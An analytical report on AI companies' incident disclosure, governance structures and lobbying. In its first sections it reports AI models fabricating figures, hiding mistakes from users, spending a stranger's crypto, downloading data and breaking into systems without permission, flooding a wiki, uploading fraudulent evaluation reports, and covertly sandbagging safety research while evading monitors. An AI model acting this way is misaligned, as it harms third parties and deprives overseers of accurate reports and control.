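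Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect somebody outside the company go on this slow track, with only an initial notice "as soon as possible". This probably explains why the Medicare breach was missing from the reports OpenAI published that day. OpenAI has therefore promised to be quickest about the cases that matter least to outsiders. Victims often need time to repair a flaw before it becomes public, but that doesn't justify having no deadline for telling the victims themselves.

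OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one case a model made up a county's earnings figures, and in another a model edited its own notes to hide mistakes from users. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI had known of these cases for between 38 and 114 days before publishing the reports.

By mid-October the total had reached 19. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added that week all happened in June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. One model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a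 government website without permission.

These delays had different causes. OpenAI was slow to tell people about the six September cases, but in June it didn't yet know what several of its models had done. State reporting deadlines run from discovery, so they put no pressure on a company to look for incidents. New York's rule about reasonable belief is a little stricter, but it still applies only once the company has learned the relevant facts.

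In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI published the case within ten days, much faster than in the spring. It also kept publishing reports that made it look bad. In November its researchers disclosed that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work when they presented a task as safety research, meeting about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements compared with 16 per cent on matched tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag the underperformance. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for sharing the finding but called it extremely alarming.

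OpenAI has published 19 cases. It warned that its reports cover individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave. The reports also can't be used to rank companies, because a company that had looked less hard or disclosed less would appear safer.

### What outsiders found first

OpenAI did not disclose at least one incident until outside researchers had published it. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left roughly 17,000 posts there. A group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described the takeover on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

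Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen to say nothing. The company replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after others had made it public.

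OpenAI's reply may be legally correct. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. But the reply is a weaker answer to the public, because thousands of unauthorised posts on somebody else's website were useful evidence about whether the company could contain its agents, even if the posts did no damage.

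Other companies' records are shorter and in some respects no better. Google took from May to September to disclose Gemini's break-ins, the longest delay by any of them on the evidence so far. Anthropic announced its first three incidents before journalists found them (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions the announcement). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot among those that reported incidents months after they happened.

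xAI's best-known failures were of another kind. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and that July it praised Hitler. xAI blamed the first on an unauthorised change about a day later, and apologised for the second within four days. Users of X, Musk's social network, had watched both happen, so xAI had nothing left to conceal except the cause. Its speed then is poor evidence of how fast it would report a failure inside one of its own tests.

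### What employees can add

Employees see failures that no victim has noticed, but for years speaking up could cost them a great deal of money. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

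Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

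SB 53 grants part of this by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Twelve days into the law's first year, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asked staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion had not resolved.

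The protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist or posting online, so it falls short of the letter's last request. Yet employees have had most of their influence this way. Jacob Coxon made his fears public when he resigned from Anthropic in September, and Financial Express reports that several other former employees then spoke about their own departures. In November a journalist reported employees' fears about unreleased models.

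These accounts give outsiders a rare view of what people inside the companies think, but they are hard to check, especially those that, like Coxon's, name nobody. Workers who quit in alarm or talk to a reporter may also be more worried than their colleagues. Regulators would learn more from a dated account of one failed test, and SB 53 protects staff who give them one. But the state keeps such reports confidential, so the evidence that is easiest to check tends to go to officials, and the public mostly hears about workers' fears.

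### Are the leaders better at warning or at reporting?

A general warning about AI applies to a company's rivals as much as to the company itself, but an incident report identifies who was responsible and can lead to lawsuits, a police inquiry or a prime minister's anger.

The leaders have been much better at giving warnings than at reporting incidents. Altman's statements in September are the clearest example. At Dreamforce in the middle of the month, he said the world should trust the companies to do the right thing. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for a month, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had still not heard of it. On 23 September Altman asked the UN Security Council for fast international reporting of incidents. Albanese, who was in New York for the same UN meetings, announced the breach that day. Nothing published shows that Altman knew of the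 breach in August, so this is not evidence that he was hiding it. But if he didn't know, OpenAI had no reliable way of telling its chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has less to explain because it announced its models' first three break-ins itself. But its models had also got into other people's systems long before anyone outside the company heard about it, and Anthropic has not matched OpenAI's published timetable for reporting such cases. Hassabis backed a slower pace in September 2026, the same month Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins.

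Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that OpenAI's new process was a step in the right direction but "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI can therefore drop it, or reclassify an awkward case as a complex one, without breaking any law. An easy improvement would be for OpenAI to promise that when it discovers a model has entered someone's systems, it will notify them within 72 hours. This seems feasible, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day.

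## How does control of the company shape what its chief executive says?

A board can dismiss a chief executive for saying too much or too little. How freely he talks about danger depends partly on who can remove him, whose interests the directors may consider, what they hear from inside the company, and what he would lose if its shares fell.

Chief executives' personal financial stakes in their companies vary a lot. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offering price, Dario Amodei's are worth about $20 billion. He has pledged 80 per cent of them to charity, so a warning that cut the share price by a tenth would cost him about $400 million and the charities about $1.6 billion. Sam Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.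 A fall in OpenAI's value would cost him little directly, but he could lose his job, as he did for five days in 2023.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

Most large American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a company's business, and the board can normally replace the chief executive.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts uphold almost any board decision that has a rational business purpose, as long as the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. The rule protects directors who let a chief executive announce a danger that could cost the company money, as long as they can connect the announcement to the company's long-term value. It also protects directors who prefer to say nothing, unless some other law requires disclosure.

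In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist argued that they could put its users ahead of profit. A Delaware judge ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not adopt a policy of setting aside shareholders' financial interests. In 2024 another Delaware judge dismissed a case against Meta's directors by a shareholder, James McRitchie, who had argued that the board should consider the damage Meta does to the rest of the economy because most investors own shares in many companies. The judge held that directors owe their duty to the value of their own company. The board of an ordinary AI company therefore has no duty to count the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the company.

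Directors can't legally avoid hearing bad news, however. Under *Caremark* (1996), they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information. Shareholders can sue directors who never set one up, or who knowingly ignored what they learned from it. These cases usually fail, but in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had infected people with listeria and killed three of them. Managers had repeatedly received positive tests for the bacteria. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and its minutes gave no sign that it had heard about the tests.

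Directors of an AI company could face a similar case if they had no procedure for hearing about dangerous test results. Judges have mostly applied *Caremark* to companies that broke the law, though, and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. California's SB 53 makes the duty easier to apply, because a large AI company that ignores its own published safety framework is now breaking the law. But *Caremark* only requires directors to learn of a danger and respond to it, not to tell the public.

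### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware law that governs both, each company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

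Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how an ordinary company differs from a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* adds that, in a public benefit corporation, the directors could have been required to consider more than the price. Directors of such a corporation could likewise accept lower revenue to warn people about a dangerous model, even if the shareholders would never recover the money.

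They would rarely be forced to. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. The section also protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Section 367 lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue to enforce the balance, so the hospital with old software can't. Such lawsuits have been extremely rare since Delaware created this kind of company in 2013, and judges have said little about what a proper balance looks like. The status mainly gives chief executives a legal defence if they are candid, and does little to compel them to speak if they are secretive.

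### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees and holds a special share for electing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

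Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

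The prospectus also limits the trust's majority. The trust freely chooses three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, including the founders, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that this director can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on such a committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to include its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

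The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they wanted a new chief executive, they would have to act through the directors they elect. If Amodei abstained from a vote on his own job, the three directors whom the trust chooses freely would be only half of the remaining six. They would probably need the seventh director, whose appointment required approval from the founders' side.

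The founders' own power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. It has no economic value, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. The seven founders hold it through a separate company in which each has one vote, so any four of them can decide how to use it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share expires if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. A founder can lose his or her place by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, among other ways, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

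Anthropic also has a class of shares for employees, Class E, which carries votes on a few specified protections but no economic rights. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

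For now, public shareholders can't remove Amodei for being too frank. The people best placed to restrain him are his sister and five other colleagues who left OpenAI with him. They may well share his views on safety, which would make it easier for him to speak openly, but they also share his interest in the company's success.

### The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors had more formal power over Altman in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have over Amodei. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

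One of those directors, Helen Toner, gave examples in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The complaint was therefore about what he told the board, not the public.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Many of them owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company fell apart. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he was back within five days and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

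OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. People often describe it as a dispute over safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so outsiders can't weigh them against Toner's account.

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but they couldn't keep him out because the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, and both the staff and Microsoft wanted him back. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors that weekend that the same thing could not happen there. Anthropic's structure is different, but employees can threaten to leave under any share structure.

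### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, had to be satisfied before this could happen, and they obtained several promises:

- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
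- A Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation can demand safeguards or stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business but may attend its meetings and see its safety information.

These promises are stronger than the balancing Delaware normally requires of a public benefit corporation, and public officials can enforce them. An OpenAI director who voted to suppress a safety warning because it would hurt sales would break the agreement.

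Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the restructuring changed much. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, so those directors would have to restrain a company they also run.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it when it was a charity, sued over its shift to a for-profit structure. At the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, which left the new structure in place. The jury didn't have to decide whether the Foundation's directors now get better information than their predecessors did.

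Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, argue in a paper that giving people power over investors to protect a company's mission can backfire. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors with power over Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream locally, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors distrusted Altman and lost their seats.

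He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of its investors could end the trust, which he thinks will keep the trustees from doing anything extreme. That may reassure investors, but a trustee who fears removal may back down when a danger is serious and expensive to disclose. The blogger loops could not find the procedure for ending the trust in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

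### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind has no separate board to protect its leader. Its founders spent years asking Google for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. The lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

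xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC found that it had dropped that status by May 2024. Its present owner, SpaceX, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's plan divides it among seven people. Formal limits on what Musk says have had little effect before. In 2018 he settled a fraud case with the SEC over a post about taking Tesla private, and Tesla agreed to have his important posts approved in advance. The SEC later told the company that he had published some without approval.

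Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 61 per cent of the votes. Meta's board can formally dismiss him, but he can replace its members. Outside shareholders have tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta has resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

Job security lets a chief executive give warnings he already wants to give, but Zuckerberg's case is evidence that protection from investors isn't enough to make leaders speak openly. He is among the hardest chief executives in the industry to remove, yet he has said less about catastrophic risk than Altman, whose board once dismissed him.

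### A costly warning and a costly silence

Suppose each company's chief executive wants to announce a danger that will cut next year's revenue by $10 billion. Then suppose he wants to hide it instead.

| Company | Who could stop the announcement? | Who inside could discover the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The board's safety and risk committee, staff, embedded evaluators |
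| OpenAI | A majority of the board, but not to protect revenue | The Foundation's safety committee, staff, embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai, Alphabet's board, or Page and Brin | DeepMind's staff and whichever Google managers they tell |
| xAI | SpaceX's board on paper, probably nobody in practice | Staff |
| Meta | The board on paper, nobody against Zuckerberg's wishes | Staff |

A loss of $10 billion is about 15 per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The directors could lawfully accept it, and public shareholders could not vote them all out for doing so. Amazon and Google couldn't either, because as strategic partners they mainly hold shares without general voting rights. But both supply Anthropic with computing power, so Amodei would have reason to listen if they complained.

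OpenAI has the best formal protection for announcing a danger, because its directors are not allowed to consider lost revenue when deciding a safety question. They could still argue against an announcement on the grounds that the danger was uncertain or that publishing it would help attackers. It might be hard to tell whether they believed this or were worried about sales.

Alphabet could afford the announcement most easily, since $10 billion is about 2.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. But the head of DeepMind has more people above him who could stop it than any of the other company heads. Musk and Zuckerberg have almost nobody above them, so they can't plausibly blame their shareholders for anything they leave unsaid.

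The directors would find it harder to deal with a chief executive's silence about a danger, because they would first have to know the danger existed. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on someone at Anthropic to tell them which test results matter. Kolter, an expert in machine learning, would be better able to question what OpenAI tells him, but he still has to know what to ask for.

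Employees appear in every row, but at companies that pay them in shares they too lose money if a warning is bad for business.

### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 AI companies' safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored each framework against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

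On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was only 20 per cent. The scores for independent oversight were worse:

- The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and only three other companies mentioned a similar role at all.
- Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff who don't run a project check whether it follows the rules.
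- Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Governance practices such as deciding who may veto a release don't require a scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty can't explain the low median.

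The evaluation also treated risk culture as part of governance. Auditors use the phrase "tone from the top" for the signals leaders send about whether staff should report bad news. A written policy is weak evidence of that tone. OpenAI could have an excellent policy on raising concerns while its managers ignored the people who used it, and a company with no policy might listen carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that commitments on paper may not match practice.

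Their scores are also a year old, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own. Its lead is therefore based on what it had written by December 2025 and may not hold for its current framework.

### Does a stock listing change the incentives?

A stock market listing gives a chief executive a new reason to avoid bad news. In a 2005 study by John Graham and colleagues, more than three-quarters of about 400 American finance executives surveyed said they would sacrifice some of their company's value to report smoother earnings. In 2009 the accounting researchers S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki found signs that managers hold back bad news. Share prices fell further after bad announcements than they rose after good ones, which suggests that more of the good news had already leaked out. Both studies covered ordinary companies, where shareholders have more power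 over managers than Anthropic's shareholders do.

Class F doesn't remove this pressure entirely. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it uses up billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion available before the share sale but had promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power. It will probably need more money, and the founders can't use their votes to make anyone buy new shares. Employees can also now see every day how a warning affects their savings.

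Axios thought some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company has a public purpose. But founder control doesn't generally seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Successful founders can demand shares with extra votes more easily than less successful ones, so the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns.

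Listing may also encourage candour. A listed company must publish regular reports, and misleading ones can lead to lawsuits. Federal law protects its employees if they report suspected securities fraud. Before the listing, shareholders needed 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares to sue under section 367 to enforce its public purpose, a stake that would have been worth $30 billion at the offering valuation. Now a shareholder, or several acting together, can sue with shares worth $2 million. Far more people can therefore bring such a case, although the lenient standard for directors' decisions still makes it hard to win.

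Legal duties may push a listed company to disclose specific events that have already happened, while concern for the share price may at the same time discourage its leader from volunteering a forecast or an ambiguous test result. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay soon after the listing, so being listed has not kept Amodei quiet. But the shares rose that day, and he has not yet had to decide whether to repeat a warning that clearly cost his investors money.

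### When directors depend on the chief executive for the facts

Most directors work part-time and have other jobs. They learn what happens in the company largely from its executives. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. If a chief executive leaves a failed test out of his report, the directors may approve a release with a clear conscience and no legal liability.

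Anthropic's trustees are further removed from running the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy and work mainly by choosing and advising directors. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This requirement is of little help if the danger comes from a model the company keeps and uses itself.

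In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers, as well as directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to those above them. A chief executive who hid a dangerous result from the board could therefore breach his duty to the company. But shareholders could enforce that duty only after learning what he had hidden, perhaps because an AI model had already hurt someone.

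Under SB 53, directors of large developers also receive quarterly summaries of concerns that staff raise anonymously, even if the chief executive would rather they didn't. The summaries don't help when staff haven't noticed the problem either, as OpenAI's staff hadn't for weeks or months after several of the break-ins in June.

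## Does their lobbying match their warnings?

Legislators, like directors, learn much of what they know about an AI company from the company itself. Its chief executive testifies occasionally, but its lobbyists talk to them all year. If the chief executive warns of catastrophe while the lobbyists fight every rule that might prevent one, the warning does the public little good.

### A test that a company could fail

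Every large AI company says it favours some kind of regulation, so that statement doesn't show whether its lobbying matches its leader's warnings. A better test is whether a leader who warns of catastrophe supports at least one binding rule against it that would burden his own company. A rule is binding if a government can punish companies for breaking it. It burdens the company if it makes the company do something new or lets somebody else stop it. The company also has to support a particular bill while officials are still deciding on it, because asking for regulation in general commits it to nothing.

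The test is lenient, since a company can oppose nine badly written bills and still pass by supporting the tenth. It doesn't apply to leaders who sincerely think the danger is small, because they have no reason to ask for such a rule.

### Europe and California before 2025

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system under the EU's draft AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use a model for risky purposes. The companies had a reasonable argument, since the same model can write birthday poems or screen job applicants. But developers know their models best, and this approach would have left them with few duties. In May 2023, eight days after urging the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if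 it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within two days.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

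OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Yet the bill was less strict in one respect than what Altman had proposed to the Senate 15 months earlier, because it did not require a licence. Meta had a particular worry because it let people download its models and could have faced legal claims over what strangers did with them.

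Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. Its main request was that the state punish companies after a catastrophe rather than for poor precautions beforehand. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Musk called it a "tough call" and said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, after what MultiState (2025) describes as a massive amount of lobbying.

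### Rules the companies already met

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and acknowledged that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did.

OpenAI wanted a way around such rules. That August, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked Newsom to count a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He didn't mention SB 53 by name. He argued that national bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information, and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. He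 had a point about the tests. But the federal agreements were voluntary, so under his proposal OpenAI could have satisfied a binding state law by signing an unenforceable agreement.

Critics object that a company can support a rule it already meets and get credit for favouring regulation while only its rivals have to change. Lehane's letter gives them some evidence, because he wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. Still, a rule that a company already meets may constrain it later. Anthropic could abandon its voluntary promise to slow or stop, but it can't lawfully stop publishing a safety framework in California.

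New York's RAISE Act was originally more demanding. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That month, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic now list RAISE among the laws they supported, but the final version was mostly the same as SB 53.

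In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that safety might be only part of the motive. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) described one of OpenAI's requests in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*: if a company's models get past another organisation's security and reach protected systems or confidential information, the company should have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. OpenAI had still not told the Australian agency about the Medicare break-in, so it was asking for a rule that would probably have placed a burden on OpenAI itself.

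### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI supported two very different bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. The first, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they met conditions such as having a public safety plan. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for it, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Supporters also feared that open-ended liability would slow development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

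WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. If he is right, OpenAI sent someone to testify for a bill whose main provision it disagreed with.

The other bill was SB 315, which requires annual outside audits. CNHI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, and Anthropic says it was the first AI company to support the bill. It passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman. The companies' support for SB 315 is the best evidence in either one's favour, because the bill was binding, dealt with catastrophic risks and added a duty that California and New York had not imposed.

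### Overriding the states from Washington

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to exempt AI companies from state laws if the companies voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The Verge pointed out that federal laws often override state ones, but in this case there were effectively no federal laws to replace them. OpenAI's plan would have left companies with almost no binding American rules on catastrophic risks.

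In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

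Companies have good reasons to want one national law. It would spare them 50 sets of paperwork, and federal testers can draw on military and intelligence expertise. Their complaint about a patchwork of state laws became somewhat weaker once New York copied most of California's law. A company that makes this complaint sincerely should support a national law at least as strong as the state laws it would replace.

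OpenAI has moved toward matching its lobbying to its warnings. In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) still described the company as favouring only federal regulation. A month later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that Congress can later make national. In September he called for mandatory national requirements. Without endorsing the whole bill, OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, including outside safety reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*) and embedded evaluators (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*).

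Lehane's September post also endorsed four California bills, but most of them would not directly restrict OpenAI. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. One regulates companies that make synthetic DNA, another regulates auditors, and a third sets up a way to approve independent assessors. The fourth, on chatbots for children, would bind OpenAI but doesn't address catastrophic risks. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models can do.

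### From publishing tests to blocking releases

Anthropic also asked for less in 2025 than it does now. Amodei said in June 2026 that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies while missing the real threats. Transparency rules, he said, would produce the evidence needed for better laws. By June he thought that evidence existed, so he proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, with safeguards against officials using that power for political favouritism.

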